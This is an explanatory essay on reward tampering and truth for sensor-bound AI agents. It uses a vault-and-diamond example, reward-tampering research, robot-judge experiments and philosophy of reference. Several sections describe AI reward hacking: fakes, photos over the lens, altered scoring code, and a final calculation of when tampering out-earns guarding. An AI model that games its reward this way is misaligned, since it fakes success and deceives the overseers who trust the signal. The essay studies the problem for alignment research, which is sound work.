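# Truth and reward for an AI that knows the world only through sensors

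## An agent that knows the world only through its sensors

An AI system that acts in the world learns about it through sensor readings, which can come from cameras, microphones, thermometers, or text and data files that serve the same purpose. The people who build the system usually care about what the readings represent, such as whether a parcel is at the right door or a diamond is still in its vault. If they train the system with a reward computed from the readings, that reward can rise because the world has changed to match what they want, or because only the readings have changed.

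This difficulty is studied in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Researchers face the partly philosophical question of what "true" can mean for a system that has only sensor readings, and the practical question of how to base a reward on the state of the world rather than its appearance.

### Actions, observations and rewards

Most work on the problem uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) describes a simple version of the set-up, in which an agent (the system that chooses) and an environment (everything else) take turns sending signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The observation is whatever the sensors deliver at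 that moment, and the reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from the history of signals.

Legg and Hutter give an agent its goal through a reward signal, because building the goal in would limit each agent to a single one, and explaining it in words would require an agent that understands language. The signal conveys only how well things are going, as treats do for a dog in training. The agent receives it as part of what it perceives. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, likewise says in lecture slides that experience is the agent's only access to the world and that reward is a special part of sensation.

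Behind the observations lies the latent state, which is how the world actually is. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) describes the simplest case, without any randomness, in two equations (here with $o$ for the observation):

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t = g(s_t)$$

The latent state at the next step, $s_{t+1}$, depends on the current state and the agent's action $a_t$. The observation depends on the state through the function $g$, which represents the sensor channel, the physical chain from a latent state to an observation (light, lens, cable, software). *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) adds random noise to both equations and uses the standard name for this set-up, a partially observable Markov decision process. The function $g$ generally loses information. In Murphy's example, an image of a door could come from many places in a building, each of which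 may require a different action.

A single observation therefore rarely suffices, so a capable agent keeps a world model, an internal representation of the latent states behind its sensor readings, which it uses to predict observations. The survey *World Models* (2026) traces the idea to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who added to a controller a module trained to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Current versions typically have one part that compresses sensory input into an internal state and another that predicts how this state changes under each action. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* sets two conditions for a good world model. It should recover all information about the state from the observations, and predicting forward from an internal state should give the same result as encoding the observations that actually follow.

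Some papers, including the survey, use "latent state" for the summary inside the model. Here, the latent state is the actual state of the world, and the world model is the AI's representation of it. They need separate names because they can differ.

### The vault

The following example illustrates all of these terms. It adapts a thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) about an AI that runs a vault's security system.

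A diamond lies on a pedestal in the vault. A camera watches the pedestal, and the AI operates the locks, doors and alarms. At the end of each night a judge, either a person at a monitor or an image-recognition program, decides whether the camera shows the diamond. The AI earns 1 point if the judge decides that it does, and 0 otherwise. Each night is a separate trial, which Murphy calls an episode. It begins with the real diamond on the pedestal and all the equipment working, and nothing carries over from the night before. Guarding, which means using the locks and alarms against thieves, keeps the diamond in place on 95 nights out of 100, and thieves take it on the other 5. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

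The route from the diamond to the point has four stations, with the sensor channel joining the first two:

latent state (is the diamond there?) → observation (the image) → judgment ("the image shows the diamond") → reward (1 or 0)

As long as the camera works and the judge reads the image correctly, the AI earns a point on exactly the nights when the diamond is still there. An AI that guards the diamond has an expected reward of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 points a night, or 95 points in 100 nights, and the owner can expect to have the diamond on 95 of those nights. Before the image arrives, the world model of an AI that has guarded all night should assign a probability of 0.95 to the diamond being there. Once the image arrives from a camera known to work, that probability becomes 1 or 0. Murphy uses the term "belief state" for a probability distribution like this, updated by Bayes' rule after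 each observation.

Yet the scoring rule counts the judge's verdict on an image, not the diamond itself. The match between 95 points and 95 nights with a diamond depends on the physical objects and people that link the diamond to the verdict.

### Goals about the world and goals about the image

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article in a web encyclopedia that covers much of AI alignment, describes the general problem. Suppose that someone wants an AI to put one apricot on a plate. The AI receives video of the room, and a human observer presses a reward button whenever she sees an apricot on the plate. This works as long as button presses coincide with real apricots on the plate, because learning to cause one then means learning to cause the other. It may stop working if the AI can easily make fake apricots that fool the observer, gain control of the button, change what a button press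 does to its input, or take over that input altogether. The article traces all four failures to the same cause. Training singles out a percept, but the person who set the goal meant a fact about the plate and assumed that there was only one effective way to produce the percept.

An environmental goal is about the latent state, such as the diamond being in the vault, while a sensory goal is about observations, such as the image showing a diamond. A companion article, Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, shows how easily an AI can learn a sensory goal in place of an environmental one. A teacher holds up strawberries in front of a webcam and labels them, trying to convey that a strawberry caused these pixels. An AI could instead learn that this arrangement of pixels is a strawberry, and might then pursue its goal by putting a picture in front of the webcam.

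During training, it may be impossible to tell the two goals apart by their results. *Environmental goals* makes this precise with a toy problem, which nobody had tested at the time of writing. In a version set in the vault, let $E_1$ be 1 when the diamond is there and 0 otherwise, and let $E_2$ be 1 when a photograph of the diamond covers the lens and 0 otherwise. At first the AI can work only locks and alarms, so $E_2$ stays at 0 and the reward is $R = E_1$. An AI that pursues the reward then does the same things as an AI that pursues the diamond. If the AI is later given a robot arm that reaches the camera, the reward becomes 1 whenever $E_1 = 1$ or $E_2 = 1$, and the two AIs have reason to use the arm differently.

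The photograph is one of several ways the score can fail to match what happened to the diamond. The table lists them with the two ordinary outcomes of a night.

| The night | Real diamond in place? | Camera image | Judgment | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding succeeds | yes | the diamond | present | 1 |
| Thieves succeed | no | an empty pedestal | absent | 0 |
| A fake diamond lies on the pedestal | no | a stone that looks the same | present | 1 |
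| A photograph covers the lens | no | the diamond | present | 1 |
| Altered camera software replays an old image | no | the diamond | present | 1 |
| A deceived viewer overlooks signs of the theft | no | an image with something wrong in it | present | 1 |
| Altered scoring software ignores the verdict | no | an empty pedestal | absent | 1 |

The AI can also succeed without being rewarded. If the camera breaks on a night when the diamond is well guarded, the diamond is safe but the AI earns nothing. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) notes more generally that a policy works from observations while the goal concerns real states, so the policy can achieve a goal without its observations showing it.

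Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) provide a fuller vocabulary for the bottom rows of the table in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. They also distinguish two kinds of interference. An agent may change the program that turns information into reward, as with the altered scoring software, or corrupt only the program's input, as with the photograph.

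Their example of corrupted input resembles the vault. An agent moves around a grid pushing rocks and diamonds, and a program rewards it for each diamond that appears in its latest view of a goal area. The view covers four squares. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a certain square. Everitt and colleagues compare these fakes to little pictures taped to the camera lens, which travel with the agent. The agent can get the largest observed reward without moving any diamonds, by filling all four squares of its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

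Everitt and colleagues define this interference by the relation between the observation and the features of the world that matter to the task, because a camera with a photograph in front of its lens isn't broken and still records what is in front of it. They allow for ordinary variation, such as an agent turning its head. In the vault, the feature that matters is whether the diamond is there, so on this reading a glass copy on the pedestal counts as interference just as a photograph does, even though the camera still works.

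All of these are forms of tampering, which means changing the sensor channel, the judge or the checker so that the signal improves while the intended goal is not achieved. Wireheading is a narrower term for an agent taking control of its own reward signal or of the readings that feed it. The name recalls experiments of the 1950s in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center pressed a button for stimulation and forgot to eat. Whether an AI would have reason to prefer tampering to guarding depends on the resources each option takes and how reliably it works.

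Rewards computed from images already go wrong in laboratories, even without tampering. Robotics researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take in both images and text, to score a robot's progress. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot whose task was to pull out a drawer. The gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, yet Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, scored the attempt 5 out of 5. The same model scored another attempt 2 out of 5, although the robot opened the drawer.

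An isolated scoring error does little harm, but training against a judge that makes such errors strengthens whatever the judge overrates. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro supply the reward, robot policies quickly find behavior that scores high without doing the task. The size of the problem depends on the judge, since a model that Schroeder and colleagues trained specially for the role led to success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with fewer than 10 for the general-purpose models.

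The cleanest measurement comes from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, because they worked in a simulator that records the position of every joint. This gave them direct access to the latent state, which the owner of the vault lacks. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Initially, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Training it against Robometer, a model that scores robots from camera images, raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.9. The same amount of training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. On a physical robot, the policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record.

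The images in these experiments were accurate, and nobody had tampered with the cameras, but the judge misread what the images showed. Of the cases in the table, this is closest to the deceived viewer, although nothing had set out to deceive the judge. A designer could also easily miss this failure, because the success rate kept rising throughout.

### Where a reward can be attached

Legg and Hutter remark that reward is strictly speaking "an interpretation of the state of the environment", so something has to interpret that state. They argue that the agent can't be free to do this itself, because a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever. In their view, the most accurate picture adds a third component to the agent and environment, a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They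 leave open what this system should consult, and in the vault there are five candidates.

- The human's judgment. A person looks at the image and awards the point if she concludes that the diamond is there. Arbital's observer with her button works this way, and so does the training of chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback.
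- The AI's own readings. A program computes the point directly from the camera data, for instance by comparing the image with a stored picture of the diamond, and no person takes part.
- The AI's inferred state of the world. The point depends on the AI's world model: the AI earns it if the model, given everything the sensors have delivered so far, represents the diamond as being in the vault. Everitt and colleagues call this a belief-based reward and credit the proposal to Bill Hibbard.
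- A verifier, which is a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a proof checker for mathematics or a test suite for software. In the vault it might be an instrument that measures the stone and accepts it only if the result falls in the range for diamond.
- The AI's report. Someone asks the AI whether the diamond is in the vault and takes the answer into account when awarding the point. The training then aims at answers that convey what the AI's world model contains, including anything that the image leaves out.

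A perception-based reward is one computed only from observations or from a judgment based on them. The vault's single point per night is perception-based, whether a person or a program checks the monitor.

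## What "true" can mean for such an agent

Suppose the vault's AI believes that the diamond is in the vault. We can ask what would make this belief true, what evidence the AI has for it, and why a pattern of numbers inside a computer should be about a diamond rather than an image of one. Philosophers call the last question the question of reference, content, or aboutness.

A camera that cannot tell diamond from glass gives the AI weaker evidence for its belief about what is on the pedestal, but it doesn't change what is there. Whether poor sensors also affect truth depends on which account of truth is right, because some accounts tie truth closely to evidence.

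### Worlds that no observation can separate

The limit that sensors place on evidence has an exact form. Two possible worlds are observationally equivalent for an agent if both deliver exactly the same observations whatever the agent does. Where chance plays a part, every sequence of actions must give every sequence of observations the same probability in both. Writing $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the worlds, and $a_{1:t}$ and $o_{1:t}$ for the actions and observations up to time $t$, the condition is

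$$P(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}, w_1) = P(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}, w_2) \quad \text{for every } t,\ a_{1:t} \text{ and } o_{1:t}.$$

Whether two situations are equivalent for an agent depends on its equipment. A vault holding the diamond and one holding a good glass copy can be equivalent for an AI that has only a camera, locks and alarms. They stop being equivalent once the AI has a probe that measures how well the stone conducts heat, because diamond conducts heat far better than glass.

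If chance plays no part, any function of what the agent has observed and done receives the same input in both worlds and so returns the same output. Otherwise, its outputs have the same probabilities in both. This holds whether the function computes a reward, an alarm or the output of a very large neural network. A more powerful computer doesn't help, since it only allows a more complicated function of the same input.

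The agent can still consider one of the two worlds more likely. Bayes' rule, with $h$ for the history of actions and observations, gives

$$\frac{P(w_1 \mid h)}{P(w_2 \mid h)} = \frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_2)} \times \frac{P(h \mid w_1)}{P(h \mid w_2)}.$$

For equivalent worlds the last fraction is 1, so the odds stay where they were before the agent looked. In the vault, thieves succeed on 5 of 100 guarded nights. Suppose, for this calculation only, that on one of those 5 nights they leave a glass copy that looks perfect on camera. The image then shows a diamond on 96 nights, and the diamond is real on 95 of them, so an AI that sees one should assign a probability of 95/96, or about 0.99, to its being real. The image rules out the 4 nights with an empty pedestal, but the odds between diamond and copy are still 95 to 1. The AI has to get those odds from something other than tonight's image, such as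 knowledge of how often thieves leave copies.

On the night of the copy, the AI also assigns a probability of 0.99 to the real diamond being there, and it is wrong. Its probabilities distinguish between the two worlds, but the AI can't use them to determine which one it is in.

Philosophical scepticism starts from the same relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* presents the argument that if you were a brain in a vat, your experience would be just as it actually is, so you don't know that you aren't one. This inference is open to dispute, since the AI in the vault has good reason to believe the diamond is there even though it can't rule out the copy.

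### Four accounts of truth

On the correspondence account, a claim is true if the world is as the claim describes it. "The diamond is in the vault" is true if the diamond is in the vault, whatever anyone has seen or concluded. *The Useful Idea of Truth*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this notion is useful in practice because beliefs determine what a person predicts, but only reality determines what happens. Someone who believes he can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe, but he will still fall. However, the account doesn't explain how to find out which claims are true, and it assumes that the claim is already about the diamond.

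On the coherence account, a claim is true if it belongs to a comprehensive system of beliefs that support one another without contradiction. This has some appeal for an agent behind sensors, which can compare a belief with its readings and its other beliefs but never directly with the world. The standard objection, raised by Bertrand Russell in 1907, is that incompatible systems can each be coherent. In one consistent story the diamond stays safe all night, and in another a guard steals it and falsifies the records. Coherence theorists can reply that the system must include what the agent observes, but this connects its beliefs to the world only as reliably as its sensors do.

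Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, argued in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that our whole idea of a thing consists of the practical effects we can conceive it to have. Calling something hard, for example, means that many other substances won't scratch it. He then applied this rule to truth, which he defined as the opinion that all who investigate are fated to agree on in the end, and he defined the real as whatever that opinion represents. His example was the measurement of the speed of light. Investigators use the transits of Venus, the eclipses of Jupiter's moons or laboratory methods, and their results converge as the methods improve.

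Peirce held that the true opinion is the one that sufficient investigation would reach, even if people accepted some arbitrary proposition instead for as long as the human race lasted. A judge who mistakes a photograph for the diamond therefore doesn't make the diamond present.

The account of truth as success in predicting one's own experience doesn't require Peirce's community of investigators. Its best source is a group of short essays by Richard Sutton, though he writes about knowledge and doesn't define truth. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) states a "Verification Principle": an AI can build and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. He argues that people can't check everything in a very large store of knowledge, so a system that relies on them to find its errors will stay brittle and small. He calls the chess program Deep Blue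 a partial success because it checked its choice of moves by searching ahead, but its human designers supplied its formula for scoring positions. The backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own scoring formula.

In a note written the day before, Sutton distinguishes verification from grounding, which only connects a concept to sensations. A robot with a visual chair detector has a grounded concept of a chair, but it needs a person to point out its mistakes. If the robot can also try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded, it can correct the detector on its own.

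Sutton (2000) describes the kind of knowledge that allows such tests. A conditional prediction specifies the state in which the agent makes it, a policy for the agent to follow and an event that ends the trial. To check it, the agent follows the policy until that event occurs, then compares the result with the prediction without anyone needing to interpret anything. In the vault, one might be that if a robot arm drags the stone across a glass plate until it reaches the edge, the plate will be scratched.

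The most radical statement is Sutton's *Subjective Knowledge* (2001), which argues that experience is the only thing we know directly. Sutton calls the physical world the best hypothesis for explaining our experience, but considers it secondary to that experience. In lecture slides, he adds that experience has meaning only through its relationship to other experience.

Together, these essays suggest that a claim is true for an agent if every conditional prediction it implies would succeed under every policy the agent could follow. This is a much stronger requirement than matching the current image. If a photograph of a diamond covers the lens, the prediction that the camera will show a diamond succeeds, but predictions about what happens when an arm reaches for the stone fail. A forum post, *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, gives a blunter version of the account. It treats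 predictions as the map and experience as the territory, and defines truth as success in predicting experience. Sutton is more cautious. He lists "knowledge is prediction" among his principles, but adds that "is" can mean "is well thought of as".

Some researchers have tried to build systems along these lines. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) describes a growing body of work in reinforcement learning, called predictive knowledge, in which agents describe the world through many predictions about their own behavior. *Making Meaning* (2019) says that such predictions have helped with control and decisions, but that it is unclear how far they amount to concepts of the environment. It mentions reasoning about objects as one of the obstacles, which matters to anyone who cares about an object such as a diamond.

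### A fake, a fire and a simulation

The accounts agree about ordinary nights but disagree when the evidence is misleading or missing. The table shows this for three claims an AI might make.

| Account | A perfect fake: "The diamond is in the vault" | A fire without a trace: "The diamond burned up" | A lifelong simulation: "There is a diamond in the vault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | false | true | depends on what "diamond" refers to |
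| Coherence | true, if nothing else in the system of beliefs conflicts with it | no verdict | true |
| Peirce | false, if any investigation could expose the fake | no clear verdict in 1878, true on his later view | depends on whether investigators can ever look from outside |
| Predictive success | true, if nothing the agent could do would expose the fake | no verdict | true |

It matters how perfect the fake is. A glass copy may fool every camera, but its density and hardness differ from diamond's, so any thorough investigation would expose it. A perfect copy would have all the effects on our senses that a diamond has. Peirce considered a similar case, the Catholic doctrine that the wine of the sacrament is really blood although it keeps every property of wine that we can sense. He called such talk "senseless jargon", because "wine" can only mean something with certain effects on our senses.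 By the same reasoning, a stone that would behave like diamond under every test, now and in the future, is diamond.

The stone on the pedestal might still not be the owner's diamond. If thieves replaced hers with a laboratory-grown one of the same cut and structure, perhaps no test of the replacement would reveal the swap. But the two stones have different histories, and the original could turn up in a thief's drawer. Peirce can allow for this because his investigators may look anywhere. An agent that can observe only the pedestal can't look elsewhere, so on the predictive account "the owner's diamond is in the vault" would be true for it.

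That dependence on equipment is the main weakness of the predictive account. For an AI with only a camera, the claim that the diamond is in the vault is true on the night of the glass copy. If the owner installs a heat probe, the claim becomes false, although nothing on the pedestal has changed. If the probe then breaks beyond repair, the claim becomes true again. A defender can avoid this by counting every test that any possible sensor could make. The account then comes close to Peirce's, but the agent can no longer do the checking itself, which is what Sutton wanted from the account.

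For the second case, suppose thieves burn the diamond in a furnace and the carbon dioxide disperses. No instrument records the fire, and the thieves die without telling anyone. On the correspondence account, "the diamond burned up" is true simply because it happened. A coherent set of beliefs could contain either this claim or the claim that the diamond is lost in a river. On the predictive account, neither claim changes what the AI should expect to observe.

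In 1878, Peirce imagined a similar case, in which a diamond forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. He argued that calling it soft would not be false. Because nobody ever tested the stone, the statement would arrange the facts awkwardly but misrepresent none of them. He also hoped that investigation, if pushed far enough, would answer every question people applied it to, but the furnace leaves no evidence to investigate.

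Peirce later changed his mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he came to accept real possibilities, or "would-bes", around 1896 or 1897, and concluded that the burned diamond had been hard after all. Its hardness is the fact that most materials would not scratch it if rubbed against it, whether or not anyone tries.

We can repair the predictive account in the same way, by saying that a camera beside the furnace would have recorded the fire. But no agent can go back to last Tuesday and follow a policy, so the agent can no longer verify the claim by trying. Something also has to make the claim true, and the obvious candidate is the fact that the diamond was burning in the furnace. The predictive account then relies on the same kind of fact about the world that the correspondence account starts with.

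In the third case, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagines a brain that has always lived in a vat while a computer supplies all its experience. His argument depends on content externalism, the view that what our sentences and thoughts mean depends on our external, causal environment (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Skepticism and Content Externalism*). A word can refer to a thing only if its users have some suitable causal connection with that thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* notes that this connection is only a necessary condition for reference, so one can accept the requirement without a full theory of how reference works.

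The brain has never had the right connection with real vats. Its word "vat" therefore refers, if it refers to anything, to whatever feature of the computer causes its vat experiences. When the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is false, because the brain is not inside that feature of the computer. Putnam concluded that nobody can think this sentence and be right. The argument doesn't cover a person whose brain someone put in a vat last night, since that person's words got their meanings from ordinary contact with the world.

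David Chalmers argued in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) that living in a lifelong simulation would not make most of our beliefs false. Tables and trees would still exist, with computation underlying them, much as we learned from physics that tables are mostly empty space. On this view, an AI that has always lived in a simulated vault can have a true belief that its diamond is there, where "diamond" means a simulated diamond. Critics who think a diamond has to be carbon will say that the AI has only false beliefs about diamonds. Putnam's condition on reference counts against them, because the AI has never had contact with carbon.

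The predictive account reaches the same result more easily. Sutton even favors picturing the mind as isolated behind an interface of output buttons and input lights, inventing the physical world to explain how the lights respond to the buttons. A brain in a vat is in this position, and the account gives no reason to deny that the brain's successful predictions are true.

Developers routinely train robots in simulators and then move them to physical machines, so the next case is realistic. Suppose an AI learned about diamonds in a simulated vault, and its developers have just connected it to a real camera. This is the reverse of the case of the person envatted last night. Someone who holds that reference depends on causal history should probably say that the AI's internal state for "diamond" still refers to a data structure in the simulator rather than to the stone, at least at first.

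For the owner's purposes, correspondence seems the best of the four accounts. She wants the diamond to be in her vault, and adding or removing a sensor doesn't change what she wants. Predictive success is better understood as an account of evidence, because it describes how an AI could test and improve its beliefs without waiting for a person to correct them. But a belief can correspond to the diamond only if it is about the diamond, and the simulated vault shows that getting the AI to have beliefs about the diamond is a separate problem.

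### Too many interpretations

Putnam also gave the most general argument that aboutness is a problem. His model-theoretic argument relies on models in the mathematical sense, where a model assigns objects and sets of objects to the words of a language. Suppose an agent has an ideal theory, meaning one that is consistent and fits every observation. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory in standard first-order logic has a model in which all its sentences are true. If that model has as many objects as the world, we can pair each of its objects with a different object in the world, leaving none out, and let the theory's words refer to the paired objects. Every sentence of the theory is then true of the world. An ideal theory therefore couldn't be false, unless something rules out interpretations of this kind.

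A simpler version starts with the intended interpretation and rearranges it. Let $I$ be that interpretation and let $\pi$ be any rearrangement of the objects in the world that sends each object to exactly one object. Define a new interpretation $I'$ by

$$I'(\text{name}) = \pi(I(\text{name})), \qquad I'(\text{predicate}) = \{\pi(x) : x \in I(\text{predicate})\}.$$

An object falls under a predicate in $I$ exactly when its replacement falls under it in $I'$, so every sentence keeps its truth value. In the vault example, suppose $\pi$ swaps the diamond and the camera. Then in $I'$, "the diamond" refers to the camera, and "is on the pedestal" applies to the camera on exactly the nights when the diamond is on the pedestal, so "The diamond is on the pedestal" is true on the same nights as before. In Putnam's example, "a cat is on a mat" stays true although "cat" sometimes refers to cherries and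 "mat" to trees.

The natural response is that causal contact with diamonds makes "diamond" refer to them. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "words refer to what causes their use", we can reinterpret "causes" and "refer" so that this sentence is also true under an unintended interpretation.

David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that this objection misunderstands the causal theory. The theory requires a correct interpretation to fit the actual causal relations, not just to make some sentence about causation true. Lewis's own solution, which he credited to Gary Merrill, was that the world itself limits the possible interpretations. Some ways of grouping objects follow real similarities and differences, and others are arbitrary. Diamonds share a crystal structure, whereas "the diamond on weekdays and the camera on weekends" picks out nothing that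 belongs together. Other things being equal, words refer to the more natural groups.

Lewis's answer would work for an AI only if its concepts followed the same natural divisions as ours. They may do so for diamonds, where chemistry provides a sharp boundary. This is less clear if the AI is trained with rewards for compressing camera images, because a class of similar pixel patterns may be simpler for it than a class of carbon crystals. Human words don't always follow natural divisions either. People used "jade" for centuries before chemists found that it covered two different minerals.

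The argument applies directly to machine learning. Suppose developers train a reporter, a component that answers questions using another model's internal state, by rewarding it when its answers match a human teacher's. In effect, training searches for an interpretation of the internal state that makes the teacher's answers true. Many interpretations might do this. For example, the reporter could connect "diamond" with the model's representation of something quite different that happened to vary with the presence of diamonds during training.

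More varied questions and a preference for simple interpretations would eliminate many such coincidences, but they would not eliminate a reporter that works out what the teacher will say and then constructs an interpretation that makes that answer true. The completeness theorem suggests that such interpretations can be easy to construct. Training therefore has to aim for truth under the intended interpretation, not just under some interpretation. It might help if the teachers were researchers who examine the network's internal workings and can say what a given part represents. They could also follow each concept from the time it first forms, much as the history of the name "Neptune" since 1846 helps to explain why it refers to that planet.

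In one respect, the swap of diamond and camera makes this problem look worse than it is. A complete swap leaves every answer unchanged, so it would never harm an owner who only needs to know whether the diamond is on the pedestal. The dangerous interpretations agree with the intended one on the questions asked in training and disagree on some later question. There are fewer of these, but the owner can't recognize them from the training results.

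Correct labels alone will not rule out other meanings of "true". Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) points out that a million cases in which the diamond is safe, and people say so, fit both "the diamond is safe" and "humans think the diamond is safe".

### Look-alikes and images

Philosophers who explain aboutness by causes run into two more specific difficulties, and both of them arise in the vault.

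On the simplest causal theory, a state of the AI is about diamonds if diamonds cause it. But the glass copy causes the same state, so by the same rule the state is about anything that is either a diamond or looks like one, and the AI makes no mistake when the copy triggers it. This is called the disjunction problem, and it counts against the simple theory because any theory of aboutness has to allow for error.

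Fred Dretske's first solution, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), was to distinguish a learning period from later use. If only real diamonds set off the state while the AI is learning, then the state is about diamonds, and reacting to a copy later is an error. For the vault, this would require keeping all copies out of training and being certain that none got in. Jerry Fodor objected that a copy would also have set off the state during training if anyone had shown it to the camera, so the state meant "diamond or copy" from the start.

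Fodor's own proposal, developed in *Psychosemantics* (1987), compares the two causal links. Copies set off the state only because diamonds do. If diamonds stopped setting it off, copies would stop as well, but the link to diamonds could survive without the link to copies. This is why responses to copies count as errors. Developers could test for this dependence in an AI, at least partly. They could train it to reject copies and see whether it still recognizes diamonds, then train it to ignore diamonds and see whether it still responds to copies. If the system has only a camera, both links probably depend on a certain look, and then the state is about that look.

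Another family of theories, including Dretske's later work and Ruth Millikan's, appeals to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping blood. Likewise, a state is about whatever it has the function of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it. In an AI, training takes the place of natural selection. The vault's training rewarded states that helped to earn points. As long as real diamonds and convincing images went together, that history fits the function of indicating diamonds as well as it fits the function of indicating images.

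Sutton's verification principle helps somewhat, because an agent that can act can test objects as well as observe them. A robot can find out that a cardboard chair isn't a real one by trying to sit on it. But a sturdy crate would also pass, because the test only shows whether something can be sat on. Similarly, checking whether a supposed diamond scratches glass would rule out a glass copy but not moissanite, a gem that jewelers use in place of diamond. Each further test rules out more look-alikes but doesn't guarantee that only diamonds remain.

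The second difficulty, called the distality problem, is to explain why the AI's internal state is about the distant diamond rather than a nearer cause. The diamond causes the state, but so does every link in the sensor channel, including the light, the pattern on the camera's chip and the image file. Correlation, if anything, favors the nearer causes, because the file accompanies the state even when a photograph covers the lens. If the state is about the file, a photograph over the lens does not make it false.

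Dretske suggested in *Misrepresentation* (1986) that an agent with several ways of detecting the same object is better placed to represent the object itself. If an AI recognizes the diamond by camera, by weight and by heat conduction, no single reading occurs every time it enters the state of recognizing the diamond. The stone is what the three methods have in common. One could still say that the state is about "this image or that weight or that heat reading". Dretske replied that an agent able to learn new signs of the same object has no fixed list of readings for the state to be about. An AI would therefore need several independent sensors and a continuing ability to connect new ones to the same concept. The vault's AI has only one camera and lacks that ability.

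Donald Davidson's solution requires a second agent. In essays including *Rational Animals* (1982) and *The Second Person* (1992), he compared the way thoughts get their content to triangulation, the surveyor's method of finding a point from two lines of sight. A child and an adult both react to a table, and each also observes the other's reaction. Many causes lie along the line from the table to each of them, but the two lines meet at the table, so their thoughts are about the table. When their reactions differ, each also has a use for the idea that one of them is wrong. Davidson held that full thought requires language as well, so two animals reacting to the same predator wouldn't be enough.

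Davidson's view is nearly the reverse of Sutton's. In *Subjective Knowledge*, Sutton says we build agreement between observers afterwards, by calibrating their senses against each other, and he sees no satisfactory way to say that two individuals have the same experience. Davidson agrees that nobody can compare experiences directly, but takes this as a reason to begin with the shared object.

Triangulation would require someone to go into the vault and look at the stone directly, and the AI would have to learn from the cases where that person's reaction differs from its own. If the judge only watches the same camera as the AI on a monitor, both are reacting to the image, so their agreement concerns the image and not what is on the pedestal. Even with someone in the vault, a copy of the stone good enough to fool a person at arm's length would fool them both.

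## The argument that any reward computed from perception can be sabotaged

The vault's AI earns its point for an image, so on a night when a photograph covers the lens it can earn the point without the diamond. Several researchers have argued that perception-based rewards are generally open to this, and that a capable enough agent would exploit it. The argument has four premises:

1. The reward is a function of observations, either directly or through a judgment based on them.
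2. The agent's actions can affect the sensor channel.
3. Some course of action open to the agent yields more reward through the channel than through the goal.
4. The agent searches well enough to find that course of action, and it pursues reward.

If all four are true, the agent will tamper. Premises 3 and 4 would be enough for this on their own, and the other two explain how reward and goal can come apart in the first place. To see how, we can add the condition of the channel to the earlier equation for an observation:

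$$o_t = g(s_t, m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ might be "lens clear" or "lens covered". The channel is part of the world, so $m_t$ is one component of the latent state, but writing it separately shows what the agent changes when it tampers. With a photograph over the lens, $g$ gives the same image whether or not the diamond is still there. The worlds with and without the diamond are then observationally equivalent, so any reward computed from the image is the same in both.

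### A hundred nights in the vault

So far each night in the vault has been a separate trial that began with all the equipment working. This protects the owner if tampering takes longer than a night. Suppose instead that the AI plans for its total score over $N$ nights. A real diamond is back on the pedestal every evening, as before, but nobody resets the camera. The AI also has a robot arm that can fix a photograph over the lens. This takes two nights, during which the arm blocks the view and the AI scores nothing. After that it scores every night.

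Guarding earns $0.95N$ points in expectation and tampering earns $N - 2$, so tampering earns more when

$$N - 2 > 0.95N, \quad \text{that is, when } N > 40.$$

| Nights | Points from guarding | Points from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 8 |
| 40 | 38 | 38 |
| 100 | 95 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 998 |

Over 100 nights the AI gains only three points by tampering, but the owner may lose much more. Once the photograph is up, the score no longer depends on the locks and alarms, so the AI has no reason to operate them.

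More generally, if honest work succeeds on a fraction $p$ of nights and tampering takes $c$ nights, tampering earns more reward over $N$ nights when $N > c/(1-p)$. With $c = 2$, an AI that guarded successfully on 99 nights out of 100 would need more than 200 nights to gain from tampering, and one that succeeded on half of them would need more than 4. An AI that always guarded successfully would gain nothing by tampering, however long it ran. Tampering therefore becomes worthwhile soonest on the tasks that an agent does badly, which are often the tasks where people most want help.

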